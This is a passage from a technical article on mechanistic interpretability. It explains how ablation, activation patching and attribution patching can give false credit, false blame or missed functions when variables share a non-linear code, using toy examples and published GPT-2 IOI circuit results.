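How often length carries a variable in real models is uncertain. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) studied seven language models on datasets about truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. Rescaling all activations to the same length barely changed how well linear probes worked, and probes that saw only the length did little better than chance. These concepts therefore depend mainly on direction.

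Length still affected the models. When Aparin and Gaintseva steered strongly, making the edited vector 20% longer reduced perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) by a factor of about 1.8 but hardly changed how well the steering worked. However, they measured the length of the whole activation, whereas *B* is the size of one coordinate. Their linear probes would have missed a variable stored like *B*.

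### Ablation that sets *B* to 1

Zero ablation and mean ablation are the same here because the average of *h* is 0. The size reader treats 0 as *B* = 1 rather than as a missing value, so every input with *B* = 1 still passes and every input with *B* = 2 fails. The sign reader outputs "negative" for every input and is right half the time.

For inputs with *B* = 2, setting *h* to 0 is what Li and Janson call spoofing, not deletion. In their example, a classifier has two possible inputs. Without the information that distinguishes them, it should ideally give each answer a probability of 50%, but if it receives the value belonging to the other input, it confidently gives the wrong answer.

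A researcher who ablates *h* to remove *A* may see a behaviour fail on half the inputs and conclude that the behaviour depends on *A*. If it depends only on *B*, that conclusion is wrong, because the failures came from disturbing *B*.

The size of the drop also depends on which value of *B* is more common. Suppose that 90% of prompts have *B* = 1 and that both signs remain equally common for each size. The average of *h* is still 0, and ablation reduces accuracy on *A* to 50% but accuracy on *B* only from 100% to 90%. A network with no information about *B* could also score 90% by always answering 1. A researcher who overlooked this might conclude that *h* matters for *A* and hardly at all for *B*, and so miss one of the functions of *h*.

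If 90% of prompts have *B* = 2 instead, the same ablation reduces accuracy on *B* by 90 points, although the network uses *h* in the same way. Replacing *h* with 2 would reduce accuracy by only 10 points. Li and Janson warn that an average can be an arbitrarily poor replacement when later computation is non-linear, and here it is the worst possible choice for *B*. Their optimal ablation, which uses the least harmful constant, would avoid the problem.

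Resample ablation lowers accuracy on *B* by 18 points whichever value is common, because a randomly drawn *h* has the right size with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

### Swaps that pass or fail depending on what is checked

If a researcher swaps in *h* from a source input and checks only whether the output matches the source's *A*, the interchange intervention accuracy is 100%. Checking only *B* also gives 100%. Both results are correct because *h* carries both variables, but concluding from either result that *h* carries only the variable tested is again false credit.

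Now suppose the swap must change *A* and leave *B* as it was. It succeeds only when the source input has the same *B* as the original, so the score depends on how the researcher pairs the inputs. The score is 50% with randomly chosen sources, 100% if the sources always have the same *B*, and 0% if they always have a different *B*. A researcher who sees 50% might decide that *h* does not carry *A*, which would be a missed function.

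DAS cannot improve on this, because with only one coordinate it can swap all of *h* or none of it.

*MIB* reports a similar failure in Gemma-2 2B, a small Google language model, on a task about the country, continent and language of cities. Swapping the whole activation vector to change only the country scored about 50% or less at every layer. DAS scored much higher in the middle layers, which suggests that the country has a largely separate linear subspace there, unlike *A* in the example. *RAVEL* (2024), which introduced the task, averages one score for changing the target attribute and another for leaving the others unchanged. In the example, swapping *h* to change *A* would score 100% and 50%, for an average of 75%.

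An intervention that does nothing can also score well. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) found that on the IOI task, leaving the model unchanged scored 100% when the variable was the identity of the repeated name, because changing that name should not change the answer. It scored 33.3% when the variable was the name's position. Similarly, leaving *h* unchanged would pass every test that only requires *B* to stay the same.

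Swapping the sign and size of *h* separately works. If the original *h* is 1 and the source's is −2, combining the source's sign with the original's size gives −1, which has the source's *A* and the original's *B*. Swapping only the sign to change *A*, or only the size to change *B*, scores 100% across all pairs of inputs.

The separate swap needs a non-linear alignment map that splits *h* into its sign and size. The map is right here because the two readers use exactly those quantities. In a trained network, a perfect score would be weaker evidence that the map is right, since *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) reached over 80% accuracy with non-linear maps even in randomly initialised networks.

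### Errors that separate subspaces would prevent

For comparison, suppose the network stores *A* as −1 or 1 in one number and *B* as 1 or 2 in another, with the same two readers. This removes only some of the errors.

| Test | Result with *h* | Likely error | Result with separate numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference for *B* | No direction | Missed function | Finds *B* |
| Mean-difference edit to switch *A* | *B* flips every time | False credit | *B* stays the same |
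| Ablation to remove *A* | Inputs with *B* = 2 fail | False blame | *B* is unaffected if only *A*'s number changes |
| Mean ablation when 90% of prompts have *B* = 1 | Accuracy on *B* falls 10 points | Missed function | Same fall if both numbers change |
| Full swap, checking only *A* | 100% | False credit | Same if both numbers change |
| Swap that must change *A* and keep *B* | 50% | Missed function | 100% if only *A*'s number changes |

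The second row assumes that *A* and *B* vary independently. Suppose instead that *B* is 2 in 80% of the inputs with positive *A* and in 20% of those with negative *A*. The average of *B* is then 1.8 in the first group and 1.2 in the second, so the steering vector for *A* adds 2 to *A*'s number and 0.6 to *B*'s. When *B* is 1, its number becomes 1.6, and the size reader outputs 2. Correlated data can cause false credit even when each variable has its own subspace. Balancing *B* across the two groups would fix this. It wouldn't help with *h*, where the mean-difference edit flipped *B* even though the groups were already balanced.

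Separate numbers also make mean ablation less misleading. If 90% of prompts have *B* = 2, the average of *B*'s number is 1.9, for which the size reader outputs 2, so accuracy falls by 10 points instead of 90. Zero ablation would still cause the 90-point fall, because the size reader outputs 1 for a value of 0 in either code.

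## Activation patching: scores that depend on the rest of the network

In the sign-and-size example, swapping *h* to change one variable worked only when the other variable matched. Activation patching has a more general form of this problem. A component's score depends on the state of the rest of the network during the patch, so the same component can look essential in one experiment and useless in another. This can happen in any non-linear network, but it is harder to avoid when components write to a shared subspace.

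### What noising and denoising measure

A patching experiment uses a clean input and a corrupted one. The component can take its value from either input, and so can the rest of the network, which gives four possible runs.

| Run | Rest of the network | Component | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | Clean | *Y*₁₁ |
| Noising patch | Clean | Corrupted | *Y*₁₀ |
| Denoising patch | Corrupted | Clean | *Y*₀₁ |
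| Corrupted | Corrupted | Corrupted | *Y*₀₀ |

Here "the rest" means everything that reaches the same point in the residual stream without passing through the component. Later layers recompute their values in all four runs.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues derive both kinds of patching from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that asks how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate step. Denoising measures *Y*₀₁ − *Y*₀₀, the pure indirect effect. Noising measures *Y*₁₁ − *Y*₁₀, the natural indirect effect. The difference between them is the interaction effect:

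interaction = *Y*₁₁ − *Y*₁₀ − *Y*₀₁ + *Y*₀₀

The noising score equals the denoising score plus the interaction. When the interaction is zero, a researcher can use either score. Otherwise, each score describes what the component does in one particular setting.

The full difference between the clean and corrupted outputs similarly includes the effect of changing the component alone and the effect of changing the rest of the network alone. The remainder is the interaction, which appears only when both change, so there is no obvious way to divide it between them.

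### Two components that write to one direction

Suppose heads A and B each write 1 to the same direction on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted input. A later part of the network reads their sum, which is 2 in the clean run, 0 in the corrupted run and 1 after patching either head. The table gives head A's scores with three different readers, and head B's scores are the same.

| Reader | *Y*₁₁ | *Y*₁₀ | *Y*₀₁ | *Y*₀₀ | Noising | Denoising | Interaction |
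|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs 1 if the sum exceeds 1.5 (needs both) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Outputs 1 if the sum exceeds 0.5 (either suffices) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Outputs the sum | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Heimersheim and Nanda describe the first two cases as AND and OR gates. With the AND reader, denoising misses both heads, while noising attributes the whole change in the output to each one. With the OR reader, noising misses both.

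The third reader shows that sharing a direction produces an interaction only if the reader is also non-linear. Suppose one head writes *x*, another writes *y*, and the reader squares the value along each direction and adds the results. If the heads use separate directions, the output is *x*² + *y*², and neither head's effect depends on the other. If they use the same direction, the output is (*x* + *y*)² = *x*² + *y*² + 2*xy*, and the last term is an interaction.

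A large interaction is not evidence that two variables share a subspace, because an AND gate produces the same interaction when its two inputs arrive along separate directions.

The sign-and-size code gives a more confusing result. Suppose component P writes 1.5 or −1.5, component Q writes 0.5 or −0.5, and *h* is their sum. Both write their positive value on the clean input, so *h* is 2, and their negative value on the corrupted input, so *h* is −2. Noising P gives *h* = −1, and denoising P gives *h* = 1.

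For the sign reader, P gets full credit from both patches, with no interaction. The size reader outputs 2 in the clean and corrupted runs but 1 in both patched runs, so its noising score for P is 1 and its denoising score is −1. The size depends on whether P and Q have the same sign, but a researcher would conclude that P increases it if they used only noising, or reduces it if they used only denoising. This constructed example shows that one component can get consistent scores for one variable in a shared non-linear code and contradictory scores for another.

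### Distance and curvature

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also derive how large the interaction can be. Let Ψ be the output as a function of the residual stream at the point where the component writes to it. Let δ*M* be the change in the component's output between the two inputs, and δ*B* the change in everything that bypasses it. If Ψ is smooth, then

interaction = δ*M*ᵀ *H̄* δ*B*

where *H̄* is the matrix of second derivatives of Ψ, averaged over the parallelogram whose corners are the four runs. Second derivatives measure curvature, or how quickly the slope of the output changes. It follows that

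|interaction| ≤ ‖δ*M*‖ × ‖δ*B*‖ × (maximum curvature in the parallelogram)

For the reader that squares a sum, the second derivative is 2 everywhere. If one head's output changes by *x* and the other's by *y*, the formula gives 2*xy*, as above.

The interaction is zero if the component or the rest of the stream doesn't change, or if the output between the four runs is a linear function of the stream plus a constant. It is also zero in a curved region if the two effects add, as they did for *x*² + *y*². Choosing inputs that produce similar activations lowers the upper limit on the interaction. Halving both changes reduces the limit to a quarter of its value, or less if the smaller parallelogram avoids the most curved region.

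This result holds for interventions in general, including those on shared non-linear codes. No fixed direction can read out a variable stored in such a code, so an output that depends on the variable must respond non-linearly within the subspace. If the component and the rest of the network both move the activation there, their effects on the output should interact. This argument rests on the theorem, since Vaidyanathan and colleagues did not test a trained network known to use such a code.

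### Misranked heads in the IOI circuit

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured both scores for all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of IOI prompts. Each corrupted prompt kept the sentence template but used three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". The table shows average effects on the logit difference, with ranks in brackets (1 is the highest). L9H9 means head 9 in layer 9.

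| Head | Class | Denoising | Interaction | Noising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name Mover | 2.575 (1) | −2.281 | 0.294 (12) |
| L9H6 | Name Mover | 1.085 (2) | −1.558 | −0.473 (142) |
| L10H10 | Backup Name Mover | 0.481 (4) | −0.368 | 0.113 (20) |
| L9H0 | Backup Name Mover | 0.076 (12) | −0.100 | −0.024 (128) |
| L8H6 | S-Inhibition | −0.021 (133) | 1.236 | 1.214 (1) |
| L5H5 | Induction | 0.020 (19) | 1.062 | 1.082 (2) |
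| L3H0 | Duplicate Token | 0.000 (63) | 0.544 | 0.544 (5) |
| L10H7 | Negative Name Mover | −1.614 (144) | 0.365 | −1.249 (144) |

L9H9's noising score is about a ninth of its denoising score. The discrepancy is worse for L9H6, which is the second most helpful head in the model under denoising but the third most harmful under noising. The four Backup Name Movers that behave most like Name Movers fall from ranks 4–12 under denoising to ranks 15–128 under noising. A researcher who kept the 26 heads with the highest noising scores would leave out L9H6 and L9H0.

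Switching to denoising removes the interaction from the score but misses a different set of heads. Noising puts all nine Previous Token, Duplicate Token and Induction heads in the top 26, while denoising includes only L5H5 of the nine. These heads help the model detect the repeated name. A corrupted prompt with three different names has no repetition to detect, so restoring one of these heads has almost no effect.

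Even within the circuit, the two rankings have little in common. The published ranks of its 26 heads have a correlation of only about 0.17, where 1 would mean the same order. The denoising scores also vary widely across prompt pairs. For 22 of the 26 heads, the standard deviation is larger than the average score.

Whether a group of heads helps or harms can also depend on the state of the other heads. Replacing the outputs of the 26 circuit heads with their corrupted values lowered the logit difference by 4.75. Replacing all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68, and the larger intervention did less damage on 860 of the 1,000 pairs. The other 118 heads explain the difference. Replacing them lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, so they seem to help, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was already ablated, because their normal outputs then favoured the wrong name.

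The same study found interactions on another task in GPT-2 small, where the model must complete a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Ablating the second MLP layer (MLP1) lowered the score by 0.374, and ablating the third (MLP2) lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the two separate drops. Each layer partly compensates for the loss of the other, so testing them one at a time understates their importance.

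None of these experiments examined how the heads or layers encode their variables. They show that interactions are large in a real language model, but not that shared subspaces cause them.

### Interaction as information

Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue that researchers should report interactions instead of trying to eliminate them. In their view, the size and sign of an interaction help to show what a component does:

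- A negative interaction with a positive denoising score suggests that other components can do the same job, as with the Name Movers.
- A positive interaction with a denoising score near zero suggests that the component works only when others are active, as with the Induction heads.
- A positive interaction with a negative denoising score suggests a harmful component whose effect the rest of the network partly offsets, as with the Negative Name Movers.

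These patterns matched the classes that Wang and colleagues had identified. That agreement supports the idea, but it comes from one unusually well-understood circuit. Vaidyanathan and colleagues warn that interactions are hard to interpret when a function is spread over many components, and that other models may not have such distinct groups.

A single interaction score also combines a head's relationships with everything else in the model. The Induction heads and the Negative Name Movers both have positive interactions, but they relate to the S-Inhibition heads in opposite ways, a difference that only patching heads together can reveal. Ablating an S-Inhibition head makes the Induction heads less useful, because less of the information they supply reaches the Name Movers. It also makes the Negative Name Movers less harmful. Without L8H6, for example, the damage done by L10H7 falls from 1.25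 to 0.62.

Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, replace the single score with three. They measure how much a component improves the prediction for every combination of the other components. The smallest gain is the component's unique contribution. Its redundancy is the gain when every other component is masked, minus the smallest gain. Its synergy is the largest gain minus the gain when every other component is masked. In the small cases above, a head feeding the OR reader has a redundancy of 1 and no synergy, and a head feeding the AND reader has a synergy of 1 and no redundancy.

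Aghilar and colleagues applied this method to ten heads in the IOI circuit, few enough to test every combination. Three of them, including L9H9, had almost no effect when patched one at a time but were important in pairs. The unique contribution of L9H6 was negative, which fits its negative noising score in the other study. However, the number of combinations doubles with each extra component, so researchers cannot test them all in a large model.

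Even a full set of interaction scores would not identify why the components interact. The outputs of the S-Inhibition heads and Name Movers may combine non-linearly in the final layers. Kadu and colleagues tested this by fixing a Name Mover's output while changing an S-Inhibition head. The Name Mover's effect on the logit difference typically changed by only 2.62%, although some changes were much larger. Most of the interaction therefore probably arises earlier, when the S-Inhibition heads change where the Name Movers attend and hence what they output. The experiment did not test that step directly, and Kadu and colleagues treat the result as exploratory.

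### Why compiled programs hide the problem

Researchers often test interpretability methods on networks whose algorithm they already know. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that builds such networks. The compiler lists a program's variables and the operations that compute them, turns each operation into an attention or MLP block, and assigns the blocks to layers. Each variable has its own subspace, orthogonal to the others, throughout the network.

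One of their programs calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". Its residual stream has 14 dimensions: 12 hold the input, one records whether the current token is "x", and one holds the fraction. Changing one of these last two values doesn't change the other unless a later block uses the changed value to recompute it.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues found no interaction in 99 of 129 compiled programs. Separate subspaces help explain this, because a block that reads only one variable does not respond to changes in the others. Two components can therefore interact only if a later block combines their variables non-linearly. A compiled program can contain such blocks, so separate subspaces do not rule out interaction.

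Compiled models also lack layer normalisation, which rescales the whole residual stream according to how much its values vary. In an ordinary transformer, this rescaling is another source of interaction between components, because a large output from one can change the effective size of every other component's output.

A patching method can therefore do well on compiled programs without being able to handle interactions or shared subspaces. Lindner and colleagues partly addressed this by training a linear map that compresses a compiled model's residual stream into fewer dimensions. The compressed models dropped unnecessary features and stored less important ones in superposition. They can be used to test linear sharing, but they don't produce the non-linear codes found in the small repeat-task networks.

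Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, object that Tracr models are also unrealistic because most of their weights and activations are zero. They instead trained 86 transformers to implement known circuits. They trained each network to respond to interchange interventions as the known algorithm would, and penalised any effect on the answer from components outside the circuit. This makes the weights more realistic while still fixing which component carries each variable.

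It doesn't determine how a component encodes its variable, so these networks could in principle learn shared codes. But Gupta and colleagues note that each model performs only one task and has too few features to show superposition. Success on either benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a method works on shared subspaces.

### How the corrupted prompt decides which variable gets the credit

Patching can detect only what differs between the two prompts. With the Colosseum and Louvre sentences, for example, it misses any component that registers only that the answer should be a city.

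The choice of prompt matters even more when one component carries several variables. The S-Inhibition heads, for example, carry a token signal (which name is repeated) and a position signal (where that name first appeared). Wang and colleagues patched these heads from six kinds of sentence into the original sentence about Mary and John, and the table gives an example of each kind.

| Names in the source sentence, in order | Token signal | Position signal | Logit difference | Drop |
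|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary, John, John | Original | Original | 3.55 | – |
| Alice, Bob, Bob | Random | Original | 2.45 | 1.10 |
| John, Mary, Mary | Reversed | Original | 1.77 | 1.78 |
| John, Mary, John | Original | Reversed | −0.99 | 4.54 |
| Bob, Alice, Bob | Random | Reversed | −1.96 | 5.51 |
| Mary, John, Mary | Reversed | Reversed | −3.16 | 6.71 |

All these experiments patch the same four heads, but the drop ranges from 1.10 to 6.71. A researcher who changed only the names would conclude that the heads have a modest effect and carry the identity of the repeated name. One who changed only the order of the first two names would find an effect about four times as large and conclude that the heads carry the repeated name's position. Each conclusion is correct about one signal but misses the other. Replacing only the last name, perhaps the most natural change, reverses both signals, so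 the result in the final row can't be attributed to either one alone.

The four-run formula also works for two variables. For the original and reversed signals, it gives an interaction of 3.55 − (−0.99) − 1.77 + (−3.16) = −0.39. This is about a ninth of the original logit difference in size, so the two effects roughly add. If the interaction had been large, the measured effect of each signal would have depended on the value of the other, even with prompts that changed one signal at a time.

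The same technique shows where the position signal comes from. Wang and colleagues patched the Duplicate Token and Induction heads using sentences with a different position signal. This reduced the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-Inhibition heads did. Changing the repeated name but keeping its position produced less than 8% of that drop. With prompts that changed only the names, these heads would have seemed almost irrelevant.

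The position signal seems to encode the distance between the two occurrences of the name, not their absolute positions in the text. When Wang and colleagues patched the S-Inhibition heads from sentences with longer beginnings, the logit difference changed only from 3.56 to 3.57.

The choice of corruption also affects the size of interactions. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues corrupted prompts with similar tokens (symmetric token replacement) instead of three unrelated names, the interactions largely disappeared and the noising and denoising rankings nearly matched. But noising would then have left all four Induction heads out of the top 26, including L5H5, which ranks second with three unrelated names. Agreement between the two scores therefore doesn't guarantee that an experiment has found the whole circuit.

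If two prompts differ in only one variable, a researcher can patch the component's entire output without knowing how it stores that variable, even if it uses a shared code. This also works for non-linear codes, as it did for *h* when the source input had the same size and a different sign. But the researcher must know which other variables the component carries and find prompts that keep them fixed. If an unknown variable changes along with the intended one, the patch will measure their combined effect.

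### Gradient approximations and the error from curvature

Activation patching needs a separate run for each component and prompt, which is expensive in a large model. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda described in 2023, estimates all the effects on a prompt from a single backward pass, the calculation that also provides gradients during training. If *a* is a component's activation, δ is the change a patch would make and *M* is the output score, then

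true effect = *M*(*a* + δ) − *M*(*a*)

estimated effect = ∇*M*(*a*) · δ

The estimate assumes that the output keeps changing at its initial rate throughout the patch. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) explains that the leading error is ½ δᵀ*H*δ, where *H* contains the second derivatives of the output with respect to the patched activation. The rest of the error grows at most with the cube of the patch's size.

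Attribution patching adds another way to misattribute function in a non-linear code. Suppose the output is *h*², which depends on the size of *h* but not on its sign. Changing *h* from 1 to −1 has no effect on the output. But the gradient at 1 is 2 and the change is −2, so attribution patching predicts an effect of −4. A researcher would wrongly conclude that the output depends on the sign. Adding the second-order term, +4, gives the correct effect of zero because the output is quadratic.

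Attribution patching makes the opposite error where the output is flat. With the AND reader above, noising one head lowers the output from 1 to 0. But a small change to the sum of 2 has no effect, so the gradient is zero and the head gets a score of zero.

*AtP* (2024) identified a similar failure in attention. When a head already attends almost entirely to one token, small changes to its inputs barely affect its attention, although a full patch might redirect it. The proposed fix recalculates the attention exactly and uses gradients only for the later steps. The paper also found that attribution patching can miss a component whose large positive and negative effects nearly cancel. Randomly dropping some paths from the backward pass makes such cancellation less likely.

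Zhang and Wang argue that such fixes are incomplete because most of the error arises further downstream. In three models, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times as large as the curvature at the patched component, and the two were almost uncorrelated. They therefore calculate the second-order term for the whole network, either once or in several smaller steps along the patch. The table shows the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

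| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Pythia-410M, factual recall | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual recall | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

The correction works well on the IOI task in GPT-2 and Llama. In Pythia, the patches are so large that a single correction overshoots and more than doubles the error. On factual recall, the correction removes little of the error, so the leading curvature term can't be the main cause of the error there.

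The IOI head L4H11 ranked seventh by true effect but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. A researcher who used attribution patching to select the top 20 heads would have missed it. Correcting for curvature moved it up to 12th.

Averaging over more prompts does not necessarily help, because the errors are systematic. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* that a component tends to have similar errors on different prompts for the same task. In a GPT-2 example, four components accounted for 80% of the total error. They reduced the error on factual recall by 75% to 79% by measuring some effects exactly and using them to correct the averages for other prompts.

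These corrections bring the estimate closer to the result of patching one component at a time, which includes any interaction with the rest of the network. The attribution error comes from curvature along the patch, while the interaction depends on how the slope changes when the rest of the network changes. An attribution score can therefore match the noising score exactly and still rank L9H6 among the most harmful heads in the model.

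## Ablation: removing one variable and disturbing another

Ablation is easier to set up than patching because it needs no carefully matched second prompt. But later layers process the replacement like any other value, so it can misrepresent the input to them. When several variables share a subspace, one replacement can misrepresent several of them at once.

### What later layers receive

Suppose a component outputs −1 when a sentence has a singular subject and 3 when it has a plural one, and the two are equally common. Later layers turn this output, *a*, into a probability of (*a* + 1)/4 for a plural verb. The table shows what each kind of ablation does.

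| Method | Replacement for *a* | Probability of a plural verb |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% or 100%, always right |
| Zero ablation | 0 | 25% for every sentence |
| Mean ablation | 1 | 50% for every sentence |
| Resample ablation | −1 or 3 | 0% or 100%, wrong half the time |
| Optimal ablation | 1 | 50% for every sentence |

A model that has lost the information should produce singular and plural verbs equally often, but zero ablation biases it toward singular verbs. Resample ablation uses only values that occur normally, but half of them come from the wrong kind of sentence.

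The mean works well here because the later computation is linear. Li and Janson show that the mean is then the best constant if researchers measure damage by squared error. Suppose instead that later layers choose a plural verb whenever *a* is above 0.5. The mean then produces a plural verb every time. Optimal ablation can't help either, because any constant produces the same verb for every sentence. Li and Janson acknowledge that a component that always conveys exact information may have no neutral value.

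A replacement can supply false information, which is called spoofing, and this can cause errors even when every activation looks normal. The replacement can also conflict with information from other components and push later layers into states that never arose in training.

Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation all delete the same information, because their replacement values don't depend on the input. Optimal ablation does the least damage by definition, so any extra damage from the other three must come from spoofing. Li and Janson measured this for all 144 heads and 12 MLP layers of GPT-2 small on the IOI task. They also compared each method with counterfactual ablation, which takes the replacement from the same prompt with different random names and so preserves most other features.

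| Method | Damage from optimal ablation as a share of this method's damage (median) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

Under the first three methods, the rest of the damage came from spoofing, which can also distort judgements about whole circuits. When Li and Janson used mean, resample or counterfactual ablation on everything outside a circuit, they found circuits that had fewer connections than the published IOI circuit and did 84–85% less damage. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size did only 29% less damage. The published circuit probably looked poor mainly because of the values that the excluded components supplied.

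These measurements concern ablation in general, but sharing gives spoofing more ways to mislead.

### One replacement for every variable

A replacement that is independent of the input carries no information about any variable, so none of the four methods can remove one variable from a shared subspace and leave the others intact.

The simplified onion code from the repeat task shows how far the damage can spread. If the token vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, the sequence C, D, E has coordinates of 1 along C, 0.4 along D and 0.16 along E. At each step, the model outputs the token with the largest coordinate, then subtracts that token's vector multiplied by the weight for that position.

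To remove the first token, a researcher sets the coordinate along C to 0. D now has the largest coordinate, so the model outputs D first and subtracts 1, which leaves D at −0.6. It then outputs E and subtracts 0.4, which leaves E at −0.24. The third output can't be E, because every unused token now has a higher coordinate. All three outputs are wrong, although the edit changed only the coordinate along C.

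Mean ablation fails in a different way. If each sequence has three tokens drawn at random from 30, the average coordinate along C is (1 + 0.4 + 0.16)/30, or 0.052. When the coordinate is set to that average, the model outputs D, E, C. A researcher might conclude that the ablated direction controls the order of the tokens.

Resample ablation and optimal ablation don't solve the problem either. About 90% of random sequences contain no C, so resample ablation usually inserts 0. Optimal ablation would use a value below 0.16, because a higher one would spoil the third output for most sequences without C. Performance would still drop on sequences that start with C.

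If each position had its own subspace, ablating the first would leave the other two outputs correct. In the onion code, the errors in second and third place come from disrupting the order in which the model reads the state, so it would be wrong to attribute them to lost information about D and E. This example is arithmetic on a simplified model, not an experiment on a trained network.

To remove only one variable from a shared subspace, the researcher needs a replacement that depends on the others. In the sign-and-size example, taking *h* from a random input with the same size makes the sign random but preserves the size. Li and Janson call such methods partial ablation because the replacement still depends on the input. They warn that the replacement may reveal information that the ablation should have removed. As with patching, the researcher must also know which other variables the subspace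 carries.

### Damage that later layers repair

An ablation can also do too little visible damage. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to the score of the model's top answer. The total effect is how much that score changes when the layer is ablated and later layers have responded. They expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, since ablating a layer could also disrupt later ones.

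They tested a 7-billion-parameter language model on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. When they ablated a middle layer, later layers restored about 70% of the lost score. Some attention layers contributed more than usual, and some MLP layers that normally lower the top answer's score lowered it less. Wang and colleagues had suspected that backup heads arise from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network, but this model was trained without dropout.

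McGrath and colleagues use two toy circuits to show why a null result is ambiguous. In both circuits, one component outputs *x*, which normally equals the input *u*, and a later component adds a second term.

| Circuit | Second term | Normal output | Output after setting *x* to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | −*x* | 0 | 0 |
| Self-repair | 0 if *x* = *u*, otherwise *u* | *u* | *u* |

Ablating *x* doesn't change the output of either circuit. In the erasure circuit, *x* contributes nothing to the result, but in the self-repair circuit it normally supplies the whole result, and a researcher who relied on the ablation would miss its function there.

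Rushing and Nanda's *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) extended this work to single attention heads and ordinary text. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's score minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head normally adds 0.5 but the score falls by only 0.2 without it, self-repair is 0.3. Across several model families, they found that self-repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly between tokens, and that ablating a head sometimes raised the correct token's score.

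Part of the repair came from normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a factor proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so normalisation enlarges what remains. If *S* is the factor before the ablation and *S*′ the factor after it, and nothing else responds,

change in score = (*S*/*S*′ − 1) × original score + (*S*/*S*′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the original score is 10, the head's direct effect falls from 0.5 to 0, and *S*/*S*′ is 1.02. The score then changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31, so a 2% change in scale hides more than a third of the head's direct effect of 0.5.

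Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that normalisation compensates for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers. They also compared types of ablation on the tokens where one head in Pythia-160M had its largest direct effect. Zero ablation reduced the scaling factor on all of these tokens, mean ablation on 98.75% and resample ablation on 90.66%.

An ablation can change the result of a task that never used the ablated component, because removing the component can change the scaling factor used in normalisation. This can happen even when the variables occupy separate subspaces, but researchers can rule it out by holding the scaling factor at its original value.

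Some neurons also compensate for an ablated head by no longer counteracting it. Suppose a head adds 1 to a score and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response. Ablating the head removes both contributions, so the score falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found that a few neurons often account for much of this compensation. In Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most, out of 11,008 in a layer, made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases they examined. Different neurons compensate on different prompts, so a researcher can't identify them once and switch them off.

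Uneven repair could make ablations of shared subspaces particularly misleading. Suppose that ablating such a subspace would lower the scores on two tasks by 1 each without repair, but later layers restore 70% of the first loss and none of the second. A researcher would measure drops of 0.3 and 1 and conclude that the subspace matters mainly for the second task. No experiment has shown this for a known shared code, but repair varies between heads and tokens, so it is unlikely to be equal for both tasks.

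### A harmful head with a useful role

Ablating a component on a single task can accurately measure its effect on that task but give a wrong idea of its function. A researcher who studied only the IOI task, for example, might conclude that the Negative Name Mover L10H7 is a defect, because removing it improves performance.

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2023) found that head L10H7 has a useful role in ordinary text. When earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared, L10H7 attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers that token's score. For example, earlier layers may complete "All's fair in love and" with "love", and suppressing the repetition makes "war" more likely. The head looks harmful on the IOI task only because the right answer there is a copied name.

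To test this explanation, McDougall and colleagues ablated everything the head did except copy suppression. Copy suppression alone preserved 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions across a large sample of web text. They also found that removing the head's direct effect changed the model from slightly overconfident to underconfident.

Copy suppression also explains some of the self-repair on the IOI task. When researchers ablate the Name Movers, L10H7 and the other Negative Name Mover have less copying to suppress, so they lower the right answer less. These two heads account for 39% of the repair. The backup heads instead attend more to the name once the Name Movers stop copying it, and copy it themselves.

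This error can occur without a shared subspace, since one mechanism can help on one task and harm another. Sharing makes the error harder to detect, because a component with these mixed effects might instead carry two variables. McDougall and colleagues could distinguish these explanations only by testing the mechanism on a wide range of text.

### Directions that later layers erase

A direction may also carry different variables at different depths. Elhage and colleagues suggested in 2021 that some components clear information from the residual stream once the network has used it, which would free the space for other information. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) reports a clear case of this erasure in GELU-4L, a small four-layer transformer.

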